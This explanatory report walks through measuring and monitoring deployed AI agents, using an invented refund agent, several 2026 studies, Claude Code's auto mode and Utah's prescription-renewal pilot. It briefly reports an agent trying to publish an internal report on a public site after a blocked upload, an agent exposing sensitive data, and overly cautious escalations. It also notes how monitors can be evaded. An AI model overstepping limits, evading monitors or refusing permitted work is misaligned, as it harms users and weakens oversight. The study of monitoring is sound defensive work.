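The finished map has one state for each label, plus a starting state. Across twelve public datasets, the maps had between 7 and 43 states, and software built each in about a tenth of a second or less.

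The software then counts how often each step followed each state in past runs. An unlikely step gets a high surprise score:

```
surprise = −log2(probability of this step from this state)
```

Suppose that after checking the policy, the invented agent pays the customer 80% of the time and opens payroll records 0.1% of the time. Paying has a surprise of 0.3 bits, and opening payroll records has a surprise of about 10 bits. The method adds one to every count, so a step that has never happened before gets a small probability instead of zero.

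To predict failure, Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes, using these surprise scores along with details such as message lengths and error rates in each state. They then tested it on complete runs it had not seen, measuring AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). It scored 0.80 for the coding agent SWE-agent. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, it scored 0.94 for telecoms, 0.86 for the airline and 0.78 for retail.

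The map records which steps an agent took, but not whether their contents were right. If the hypothetical refund agent pays $60 instead of $40, its run follows the same path. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that a run designed to imitate the usual pairs of steps could fit the map perfectly.

A score like this can also come mostly from the length of a run, since agents that get stuck tend to run longer and agents that give up stop early. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) therefore recommends reporting how much a monitor improves on transcript length alone. Cho and colleagues made this comparison for SWE-agent, where length alone scored 0.66 and the structure of the run scored 0.79.

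The comparison depends on how researchers adjust for length. When Zhao and colleagues added information about how steps depend on each other, their score on another set of coding runs rose by 0.147 with a simple adjustment for size, but the gain disappeared with a more flexible one. On customer-service runs, a gain of about 0.045 remained with either adjustment.

Failure was also harder to predict in customer service than in coding in these tests. The best method for predicting failure from partial traces had an average score of 0.82 on coding runs and 0.65 on airline and retail runs. Reading the complete traces raised the best scores only to 0.85 and 0.67. The retailer should therefore not expect a monitor that works well on coding agents to work as well on refunds.

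### When 85.9% precision is close to chance

Cho and colleagues also simulated a live monitor by replaying stored runs one step at a time. The monitor starts once a run reaches a tenth of the average length. It raises an alert either if the run repeats itself beyond a learned threshold and meets a condition on the number of different states visited, or if the agent stays in one state for five steps in a row. On SWE-agent runs, the monitor raised alerts 32% of the way through on average, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged went on to fail.

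That share is the monitor's precision. Of all the SWE-agent test runs, 84.3% failed, so flagging runs at random would have been right just as often. Dividing precision by this base rate gives the lift, which is 0.859 / 0.843, or 1.02. A flagged run was therefore only 2% more likely to fail than a run picked at random.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| SWE-agent test runs | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
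|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 322 | 15 | 337 |
| Succeeded | 53 | 10 | 63 |
| Total | 375 | 25 | 400 |

The monitor flagged nearly every run, including 53 of the 63 that succeeded. Of the 25 runs it did not flag, 15 failed. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run gives a slightly higher F1 score than the monitor does (0.914 versus 0.904). They point out that the monitor's scores still rank failing runs above successful ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run.

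The other datasets have different base rates. In the table below, those rates and all the figures in the last column are calculated from the published results.

| Runs | Base rate of failure | Precision | Lift | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 84% | 85.9% | 1.02 | 95.5% | 84% |
| τ²-bench airline | 60% | 76.0% | 1.27 | 79.2% | 37% |
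| τ²-bench retail | 33% | 31.0% | 0.95 | 60.0% | 65% |
| SWE-smith (synthetic coding) | 16% | 16.0% | 1.00 | 100% | About 100% |

On retail tasks the monitor did slightly worse than chance. About 33% of all runs failed, compared with 31% of the runs it flagged. The gap is small enough to be luck, so it is safest to conclude that the alerts contained no useful information. Cho and colleagues attribute the result to a map too coarse for repetition to distinguish failures from successes, and say that such tasks need their own rules.

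A stricter threshold can make a monitor more useful even if it catches fewer failures. When Cho and colleagues flagged only the most repetitive SWE-agent runs, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures and flagged no successful runs. The test included only 63 successful runs, so by the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### Models that read traces

A language model can use information that other monitors don't, such as the customer's words or the wording of a policy. But in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the median full trace had about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000, too many for most of the models they tested. So they also made a compact version with one line per span, showing its duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview.

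Checking all 275 traces with DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model in the study, cost $16.45 for the full versions (about 6 cents each) and $1.91 for the compact ones (about 0.7 cents each). At those rates, checking the invented agent's 10,000 weekly runs would cost about $600 a week with full traces or $70 with compact ones. The model was no less accurate with compact traces. Its first guess was right for 24.8% of the faults, compared with 21.6% with full traces and about 9% for random guessing.

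The model's results varied widely between kinds of fault.

| What happened in the run | Correct answer in the model's top three (of 25 runs) |
|---|---|
| A tool returned an error | 24 |
| A request to another agent timed out | 23 |
| A tool took 15 seconds longer than normal | 11 |
| A task went to the wrong agent | 10 |
| A tool returned altered data | 4 |
| The agent repeated the same call | 2 |
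| A safety check passed a request it should have blocked | 1 |
| A tool returned far too much text | 0 |

The monitor also correctly identified 22 of the 25 fault-free runs. The faults it found most often were those with an explicit error message, which a fixed rule could also have found. Most of the faults it missed can be recognised only by someone who knows what should have happened.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by showing the models a healthy run on the same input for comparison. The comparison raised a 14-billion-parameter model's identification rate by 55 percentage points for oversized outputs and 35 points for slow tools. It did not help the model spot the faulty safety check, because both runs recorded a pass. A retailer rarely has a matching healthy run, but it can give its monitor the policy and the payment record.

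A model's verdict can also change when it reads the same trace again. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test, DeepSeek-v4-pro changed its first guess on 48% of traces, but its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. An organisation can therefore measure such a monitor's average accuracy reliably and still have little reason to trust any single verdict. The study tested five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families without examples or special training, so other models, or the same models with better instructions, may do better.

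### Replaying runs to see whether an intervention helped

A correct alert is of little use if the response to it doesn't change the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and send emails. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, down to the cent.

To test an intervention, they return the simulated shop to its exact state before a chosen step. They replace the agent's action with the overseer's, then let the same agent continue by itself, five times. They also replay the agent's original action from the same point five times. This second set serves as a placebo, because an agent may succeed on another attempt without any help. The score, which they call causal repair, is the difference:

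```
causal repair = success rate after the overseer's action
              − success rate after the agent's original action
```

The placebo replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, an overseer would get credit for those recoveries.

In one failed run, an agent paid a customer for late deliveries but left required information out of the email. Seven overseers corrected the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one of five when it repeated its original action as a placebo, so their causal repair was 80 percentage points. Another overseer changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then succeeded in none of five attempts, compared with three of five under the placebo, so this intervention lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points.

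In the first of the study's two parts, 13 models each read 62 complete failed runs, knowing that the runs had failed, and chose one action to change. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but none of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired.

In the second part, five models supervised runs as they unfolded. Of these runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the models were not told which. Before each irreversible action, the supervising model could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once per run. The net score subtracts five points for each intervention to account for the disruption to the agent.

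| Supervisor | Net score | Improvement on failing runs | Interventions on successful runs | Tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 1,008 |

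All five supervisor models intervened in nearly every failing run, so they differed mainly in how much their interventions helped. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 45.2 points when it studied the failures afterwards, but only 30.6 when it supervised the runs live. It often stepped in early and made the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The three other models that did both jobs showed no significant difference between them. An organisation that chooses a supervisor by how well it explains past failures may therefore choose the wrong one.

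The supervisors' mistakes did little damage here. When they interrupted successful runs, the agent usually completed the task anyway. Their mistakes might do more damage in work where a single wrong action does lasting harm.

The results come from one simulation, in which one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis also kept only runs with stable outcomes. A failure qualified if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and at least four of five replays, so the results provide little evidence about occasional mistakes. Their conclusion about live supervision is based on few runs, and they ask for more runs and a second environment to confirm it.

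Checking every irreversible action also takes a lot of computing. If the invented refund agent took three such actions per run, a live supervisor would make 30,000 decisions a week and, at the rates in the table, generate between 30 million and 260 million tokens.

### Ten harmful runs in 10,000

In ReplayRCA, 71% of the supervised runs were heading for failure. Serious harm is usually far rarer in live work, so a larger share of the same monitor's alerts would be false alarms.

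Suppose 10 of the invented agent's 10,000 weekly runs are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| Invented figures | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

The monitor raises about 209 alerts, of which only 9 (4.3%) are real. The general formula is:

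```
precision = catch rate × base rate
            ÷ [catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]
```

Catching more harmful runs barely improves precision. If the monitor caught all ten, 10 of 210 alerts would be real, or 4.8%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 2%, about 9 of 29 alerts would be real, or 31%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

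Even so, the invented monitor with 4.3% precision is far more useful than the SWE-agent monitor with 85.9%. A run it flags is 43 times as likely to be harmful as a run chosen at random, a lift of 43 compared with 1.02 for the SWE-agent monitor. Reviewing a week's 209 alerts at five minutes each takes about 17 hours and finds nine harmful runs. Reviewing 209 random runs each week would take just as long and find about one harmful run every five weeks.

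Naagarajan and Streif reached a similar conclusion from tests on agents that handle airline bookings, retail requests and calculations. They found precision between 6% and 25% at realistic failure rates, and recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review rather than to replace that review. Their method worked best on runs where the agent gave up early and less well on runs that ended in a confident wrong answer.

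The 2% false-alarm rate here is per run. If the hypothetical monitor instead wrongly flagged 2% of steps, with each error independent of the others, about 45% of runs would contain at least one false alarm.

A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose the invented retailer gives the 209 flagged runs to a slower model that keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. About 28 alerts would remain, 8 of them real. But the second check would discard one harmful run the first had caught, and it would remove far fewer false alarms if the two checks tended to make the same mistakes.

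Two-stage checking can also reduce the computing needed for monitoring. Anthropic runs a lightweight check on all traffic to its models and a more compute-intensive one on the small share that looks risky. Srikumar and Nguyen report that this cut the extra computing needed for its classifiers from 23% to about 1%. However, a harmful run that the first check misses never reaches the second.

### What the record cannot establish

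A monitor can assess only the data it receives, so even one that read traces perfectly would miss an unlogged payment that the hypothetical refund agent sent from inside a script. False entries are just as hard to detect. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the models usually classified the run with the faulty safety check as healthy, because the log contained a normal-looking approval. To catch such cases, the retailer has to compare the log with another source, such as the payment ledger. Logging more of the agent's thinking does not solve the problem, because a model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to its behaviour.

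Some harm occurs only after the monitor checks the run. A monitor would have classified the invented coffee-machine refund as normal, because the complaint came 19 days later. When the retailer measures how many harmful runs its monitor catches, it should allow time for complaints to arrive, or it will overestimate the monitor's performance.

The record also can't show whether the agent had the right goal. Suppose the invented retailer tells customers it has extended its return period from 30 to 60 days but forgets to update the policy page the agent uses. The agent will refuse refunds to customers who deserve them, and a monitor that reads the same page will approve every refusal because it matches the agent's instructions. Unusually frequent refusals might attract attention, but the retailer would need to check what it told customers to see that the instructions were wrong.

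Similarly, a log of the tools an agent used cannot establish every permission it needs. For some configurations in *CatchBench*, the label "unneeded" meant that the agent had permission to use a tool but didn't use it in a recorded run. Zhao and colleagues warn that this is only a rough sign, because the agent might need the tool for a different request.

The monitor and the agent may make the same mistake. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful runs and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 5%, and if they always miss the same runs, the second check adds nothing. For example, Anthropic's human testers were less likely to catch dangerous commands that its automated check had missed than those it had blocked.

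Using the same model for both jobs could make such shared errors more common, for example if the model misinterprets a clause in the refund policy. But a model can evidently correct some of its own mistakes on review. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the second-best supervisor in ReplayRCA, even though it had produced most of the failing runs.

Shared errors also affect how people evaluate monitors. Zhao and colleagues used models to label some of their configurations, counting a permission as excessive only when two models agreed. The labels therefore left out any problem that either model had missed, and both models would have appeared to find every problem if scored against them. The researchers scored a third model instead. They caution that even models from different companies may share preferences, so agreement between them does not prove that a label is right. The retailer should have people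 label at least some of the runs it uses to test a monitor.

### How long harm can continue before anyone notices

A monitor that catches a problem after a week may count as a success in a test but do little to help the people affected. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before it was caught, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. They don't say whether a monitor or a person noticed. The failures in Wu's personal-assistant study lasted far longer, up to 60 days.

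A fault in every run of the hypothetical refund agent would affect about 120 customers in two hours, and could affect 10,000 if staff didn't notice it until a review a week later.

The monitor's own delay may be the smallest part of detection time. Suppose the retailer's monitor raises an alert one second after a bad payment, but the alert joins the end of a queue of 209. One reviewer working through the queue in order, at five minutes per alert, would need about 17 working hours to reach it. The retailer should log when the harm began, when the monitor raised the alert, when someone read it and when someone stopped the agent. The gaps between these times show whether the retailer needs a faster monitor, fewer false alarms or more reviewers.

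How early a monitor acts in a run also matters. A fixed rule can stop a payment before it is sent, but a model that reads only finished traces can flag it only afterwards. The SWE-agent monitor raised its alerts about a third of the way through a run, which would leave time to stop most of the work. On retail tasks it raised them 63% of the way through, when a refund agent might already have paid.

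### Testing a monitor by planting known faults

Random audits rarely find the harmful runs that a monitor missed. If 10 runs in 10,000 are harmful and the monitor misses one, a random audit of 300 runs has about a 3% chance of finding it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which examines faults in the messages between agents, says that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use. Teams can instead create faults on purpose and count how many the monitor flags.

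This test evaluates the monitor, whereas Rabanser and colleagues caused tool failures to see whether agents could still complete their tasks. A monitor that never reports the planted faults may fail this test even if the agent recovers from all of them and passes theirs.

The invented retailer should plant its faults in a copy of its systems. For each fault, it should also run the same request without the fault. If the monitor flags both runs, it may be reacting to the request instead of the fault.

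The retailer then has to check that each fault happened and left evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared every faulty trace with the healthy run on the same input and repaired any fault that hadn't worked. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026), a study of software written by models, measures the quality of logs with a "fault signals rate":

```
fault signals rate = planted faults that left a sign in the log ÷ all planted faults
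```

This rate separates weaknesses in the log from weaknesses in the monitor. Suppose the invented retailer plants 50 faults of each of four kinds.

| Planted fault (invented figures) | Left a sign in the log | Monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds an order twice | 50 of 50 | 48 |
| The refund exceeds the price paid | 50 of 50 | 45 |
| The agent skips the identity check | 50 of 50 | 30 |
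| A script makes an unlogged payment | 10 of 50 | 7 |
| Total | 160 of 200 | 130 |

Of all the faults, 80% left a sign in the logs. The monitor caught 81% of these, or 65% of the total. A better monitor could catch more of the skipped identity checks, but detecting the hidden payments would require better logging or a comparison with the ledger.

The 65% applies only to this mix of faults. If 70% of the harmful runs in live work were hidden payments and each of the other kinds made up 10%, the same monitor would catch about 34%. The retailer should keep a separate catch rate for each kind. These rates are also uncertain. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 runs, the true rate could be from about 78% to 97%.

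The monitor must not have access to information that identifies the planted faults. Zhang and colleagues removed every marker of the planted fault from the traces and hid the folder names, which would have revealed the fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each planted fault on the span it affects. These marks make scoring easier, but the retailer would have to remove them before giving the trace to the monitor.

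Planting a fault can also leave accidental clues. In one of the sources used for *CatchBench*, the permission a task needed always came first in the list. A rule that looked only at the order found all 510 unneeded permissions without a single false alarm, although it knew nothing about permissions. Zhao and colleagues require planted faults to pass five tests before they count as evidence:

- the fault matches a documented kind of failure
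- a program that looks only for signs of the planting can't easily find it
- the altered runs otherwise resemble unaltered ones
- the labels don't depend on any monitor's output
- people confirm that the fault is real

Neither of the two sets of faults that the researchers planted in real runs passed all five tests. One failed because each edit left a sign that a simple program could detect every time. The researchers therefore use the results on both sets to understand how the methods work, not to measure how well they catch failures. The retailer can apply the second test by writing a very simple program, such as one that flags the longest runs, and checking whether it scores as well as the monitor.

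The retailer can get a realistic false-alarm rate from live runs but not from the planted-fault test, whose 200 requests contain too little of the variety in live work. If the hypothetical monitor flags 209 of 10,000 live runs and staff find that 200 of those alerts are false, the false-alarm rate is about 2%.

If a language model reads the traces, the retailer should show it each planted fault several times, since its verdict may change. The retailer also has to repeat the whole test when it updates the agent. Naagarajan and Streif found that a statistical profile of one agent's normal runs did not carry over to a different agent, so a monitor that passed the test last month may be comparing this month's runs with the old version's behaviour.

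## Turning the measures into alerts and limits on autonomy

Monitors check individual runs for problems. The weekly completion, exception and takeover rates can show that the agent as a whole has changed, but they also vary by chance. An organisation has to decide beforehand how large a change should trigger an investigation, and how much the agent may do during that investigation.

### Setting a baseline and detecting change

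A control chart plots a rate over time, with a line at its usual level (the baseline) and a limit on either side. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s. The limits normally lie three standard deviations from the baseline, where the standard deviation measures how far the rate tends to stray by chance. For a rate p calculated from n runs:

```
limits = p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n]
```

People take over 3.5% of the invented refund agent's 10,000 weekly runs. The standard deviation is about 0.18 percentage points, so limits set three standard deviations either side are about 2.95% and 4.05%, or roughly 295 and 405 takeovers. If nothing has changed, the rate will fall outside these limits in only about one week in 370. A week with 430 takeovers therefore needs an explanation, while 380 is within normal variation. A fall from 350 takeovers to 250 also needs an explanation, because the agent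 may have improved or may merely have stopped asking for help.

The limits are much wider for a small agent. The table shows how often the limits would detect a rise in the takeover rate from 3.5% to 7%.

| Runs counted (invented) | Limits | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (one week of a small agent) | 0% and 7.4% | 43% |
| 800 (four weeks of a small agent) | 1.6% and 5.4% | 96% |
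| 10,000 (one week of the refund agent) | 2.95% and 4.05% | Almost 100% |

With 200 runs a week, a doubling would go unnoticed in more than half of weeks. Combining four weeks makes the chart far more sensitive, but the problem may then last a month before anyone acts. Staff can also look for long streaks of weeks above the baseline. If each week is equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance that any given eight weeks in a row all fall above it is 1 in 256.

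The baseline should come from a period in which the agent, its tools and the refund policy stayed the same. One week of the hypothetical agent's runs would give an estimate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and twelve weeks to within 0.1. Staff should leave out weeks when a known event, such as a payment outage, affected the rate. The formula also assumes that runs are independent. If takeovers clustered by hour as strongly as the error stops in the earlier example, the limits would need to be about 2% and 5%. When ordinary weeks often fall outside the calculated limits, staff should base the limits on how much the rate has varied from week to week.

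Verified completion is the most important rate and the slowest to chart, because it depends on audits. With 300 random audits a week and a usual mistake rate of 8.4%, the chart's upper limit is 13.2%. If the true rate rose to 12%, the rate measured in a single week would exceed that limit only about a quarter of the time. Combining four weeks of audits would catch the rise about 90% of the time.

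A control chart only detects change. The invented agent gets about 8.6% of its claimed completions wrong, and if that rate stayed the same every week, the chart would never raise an alert. And if staff recalculate the baseline every few months, it can shift with the agent's error rate, so the chart may miss a gradual decline. The retailer therefore also needs a fixed limit based on how many mistakes it is willing to accept.

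### Why one average is not enough

Suppose the invented retailer gives a new version of its agent 1,000 of the week's 10,000 runs. People take over 7% of those and 3.5% of the rest, for a total of 385 takeovers, or 3.85%, which looks normal on the overall chart. On a separate chart for the new version, the 7% rate is well above the upper limit of about 5.2% for 1,000 runs.

Changes in different types of task can also cancel out in the average. If an update raised verified completion from 85% to 90% on 3,000 lost parcels and lowered it from 80% to 70% on 1,500 damaged items, it would gain 150 correct runs and lose 150. The average would stay the same, but customers with damaged goods would be worse off.

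Splitting wrong runs by severity matters because a $5 overpayment and a refund to a stranger each count as one. Charts are little help with the rarest mistakes. If a serious mistake happened about once a week, the chart's upper limit would be four, so the weekly count could triple without an alert. The retailer should investigate every serious mistake instead of waiting for a rate to change.

Each additional chart adds false alarms. Thirty charts would produce one about every 12 weeks, which is manageable, but 300 would produce almost one a week.

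### Reading the measures together

A change in one rate usually has several explanations. Comparing it with the others helps staff decide where to look first.

| Joint reading (invented refund agent) | Possible meaning | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion steady, verified completion falling | The agent reports success on more wrong refunds | Audit failures by task type and version, and check that the verification method hasn't changed |
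| Takeovers falling, later complaints rising | Requests that needed a person no longer reach one | Read the traces behind the complaints and find where the agent should have asked |
| Exceptions falling, verified completion falling | Software hides errors, or logging has broken | Cause known failures in a test copy and count how many appear in the log |
| Exceptions rising, verified completion steady | Detection has improved, or the agent needs more retries | Compare logging versions, then look for duplicate payments and higher costs |
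| Takeovers rising, verified completion steady | The agent asks too often, or harder requests have arrived | Replay a sample of takeovers to see how many were needed |
| Claimed completion rising, repeat contacts rising | The agent closes requests without solving them | Follow individual orders across several runs |
| Every rate improves in the same week | Records are missing, or the work has become easier | Compare the number of runs with the number of requests received |

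The retailer knows the claimed completion rate the same day and the audit results within a week, but complaints may take a month to arrive. The latest week will therefore seem to have the fewest complaints. Staff can correct for this by comparing weeks at the same age, for example by counting only complaints made within 14 days of the run. But the hypothetical agent would complete about 20,000 more runs in those 14 days, so the retailer can't rely on complaints alone to reveal a serious fault quickly.

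### Matching the response to the risk

In section 2.3.3 of its framework, IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert, such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. It also suggests monitoring the conversation with the user, the tool calls and the model's reasoning separately, so that staff can see where a failure began.

The amount of human review should match the risk. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one may halt the agent until a person has assessed it. If an agent malfunctions catastrophically or an attacker takes it over, IMDA recommends measures such as terminating the agent and using a fallback. IMDA doesn't set numerical thresholds, so each organisation has to choose its own. The invented retailer could use six responses.

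| Response | Example trigger (invented) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A look-up times out once and then works | The agent continues |
| Queue for review | The weekly takeover rate falls below its lower limit | The agent continues, and an employee investigates within a working day |
| Require approval | A new version makes more mistakes on damaged goods | The agent prepares those refunds and an employee decides them |
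| Pause | One order is about to receive a second refund | The run waits until an employee has checked the ledger |
| Undo | A refund is on its way to the wrong account | An employee cancels the payment and corrects the order |
| Stop | Payments appear that match no logged tool call | Staff remove the agent's access to the payment account |

Staff can combine these responses, but the order matters. They should pause a run before they reverse its payment, or the agent may detect that the payment is missing and send it again. They should also check for requests still in progress, since a payment sent before the pause can take effect after it.

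Staff should stop an agent by removing its access, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. They also need somewhere to send the agent's work while it is stopped. Handling every request by hand would take about 21 full-time employees, but the retailer has only two reviewers. The retailer should decide beforehand which customers can wait and who may order a stop at night. IMDA warns that employees who have handed a process over to agents may no longer know how to do it themselves when the agents fail.

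An alert also needs a deadline. If nobody has looked at a queued alert by the end of the next working day, the software can start requiring approval for that type of refund. Without a deadline, a busy team could leave queued alerts unread, and they would serve only as log entries.

### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the agent loses some freedom even if no one has noticed a problem. Until then, the agent usually responds to a block by looking for a safer method or asking the user. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

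The two counts catch different problems. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on something it isn't allowed to do. An agent that alternates blocked actions with harmless ones would never reach three in a row, but it would eventually reach twenty in total.

False alarms affect the counts differently too. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of tool calls. If such errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three calls. Twenty false blocks would build up after about 5,000 calls, so an agent could lose its autonomy in a very long session without doing anything wrong. Real errors are less independent, because an agent may retry a similar command that the classifier misjudges in the same way. A person can also help in that case, since the agent is stuck for no good reason.

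The rule's weak point is that it returns control to users, and Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Because a prompt that follows several blocks is rarer than a routine one, users may pay more attention to it, especially if it lists what the classifier blocked and why. Anthropic does not report how well people judge these prompts. Some actions stay off limits in auto mode however the user answers. For example, the classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

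The hypothetical retailer would need different thresholds. Its runs have about 30 steps, so an agent blocked 20 times in one run would have failed at most of what it tried. Counting blocks only within each run would also miss a fault that causes one block in each of 500 runs. A second threshold across all runs, such as 20 blocks of the same kind in an hour, would catch it.

### When to widen autonomy and when to withdraw it

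Huo and colleagues recommend sorting an agent's decisions into those a person reviews beforehand, those a person reviews afterwards, and those the agent makes alone. An organisation can then give the agent more autonomy over one kind of decision at a time.

Suppose the invented retailer wants its agent to decide refunds between $100 and $150 alone. Employees first decide 300 of these requests without seeing the agent's proposals, and a colleague settles any disagreements. Under the earlier assumptions, a review costs $3.33 and stops half of all mistakes, so reviewing $125 refunds is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than about 5.3% of them wrong. If the agent made 9 mistakes in 300, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5.2%, just below that threshold. With 10 mistakes, the upper limit would be 5.6%. The retailer could therefore allow at most nine mistakes, and should set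 this limit before anyone sees the results.

Withdrawing autonomy should require less evidence than granting it. Returning to the $100 limit unnecessarily takes some staff time, but waiting too long to return to it may cost customers money. One serious mistake or one crossed limit could be enough to restore the old rule the same day, and the agent would have to pass the full test again to regain the higher limit.

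Autonomy also depends on who uses an agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. IMDA suggests limiting all three at first, and describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this with coding agents. GovTech introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and they could use them only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools through MCP.

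During that phase, GovTech set up central logging, tested a way to connect agents to approved MCP servers from an isolated environment, and had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026. GovTech planned to add developers from other government agencies, then vendors and contractors, and to open MCP connections gradually, starting with the design tool Figma. Experience in the first phase had also led it to let agents run some commands in a sandbox without approval, to reduce the burden on human approvers.

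GovTech therefore built the controls for each increase in autonomy before allowing it. But the case study does not include the error rates GovTech saw or the results it required before moving to the next step, so another organisation can copy the order of the steps but not the thresholds.

### Why a new model, prompt or tool restarts the evidence

An error rate applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and work on which it was measured. If the invented retailer replaced the model after its agent had passed the 300-request test, the nine mistakes would be those of an agent it no longer used. The new model might make fewer mistakes on average but also make new ones, such as misreading partial returns, which the old model handled well.

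IMDA recommends listing in advance the changes that require a review. The list should cover new models and tools, changes in the business or the law, and a drop in the agent's performance. Minor changes, such as small prompt edits, can have a lighter review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one.

However, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. One added sentence telling the refund agent to hand over less often could change hundreds of decisions a week. The retailer should run the changed agent on stored requests and base the level of review on how many decisions differ.

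Stored requests also reduce the work of starting again. Employees have already decided the 300 refunds, so the retailer can run the new version on them in a copy of its systems and have people examine only the new disagreements. It can then give the new version a small random share of live runs and compare it with the old version over the same weeks. A new tool needs new test cases, because the old requests may never lead the agent to use it.

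Frequent updates make it almost impossible to gather evidence on rare failures, because each update restarts the 100 weeks of clean audits calculated earlier. For the most serious mistakes, restricting what the agent can do would be better than waiting for evidence that it is safe.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The system can't issue new prescriptions or renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases.

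| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fortune (2026), however, reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also applies the 250 to each category. With ten categories, that would mean 2,500 reviews instead of 250 before the system worked alone. Anyone planning a staged rollout should state exactly what counts toward each stage.

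The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often the AI approves a renewal and how often physicians agree, but it sets no minimum results for passing. A phase defined only by a number of patients could therefore end on schedule even if the results were mediocre. As a last resort, the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

The pilot has moved slowly. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and this was still true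 after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the AI in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is a weaker test, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

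In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the decision to a physician. Physicians considered 31% of these clinical escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That change would require new evidence for the cases that matter most, because the 91% figure covers only renewals that the AI would already approve, not the doubtful ones it escalated.

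Between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the Utah broadcaster KUER. That is at most 26%, far below the 72% the AI recommended for renewal in the early results. The two figures may have different denominators, since a request can end before the AI reaches a recommendation, for example if it can't confirm the patient's identity.

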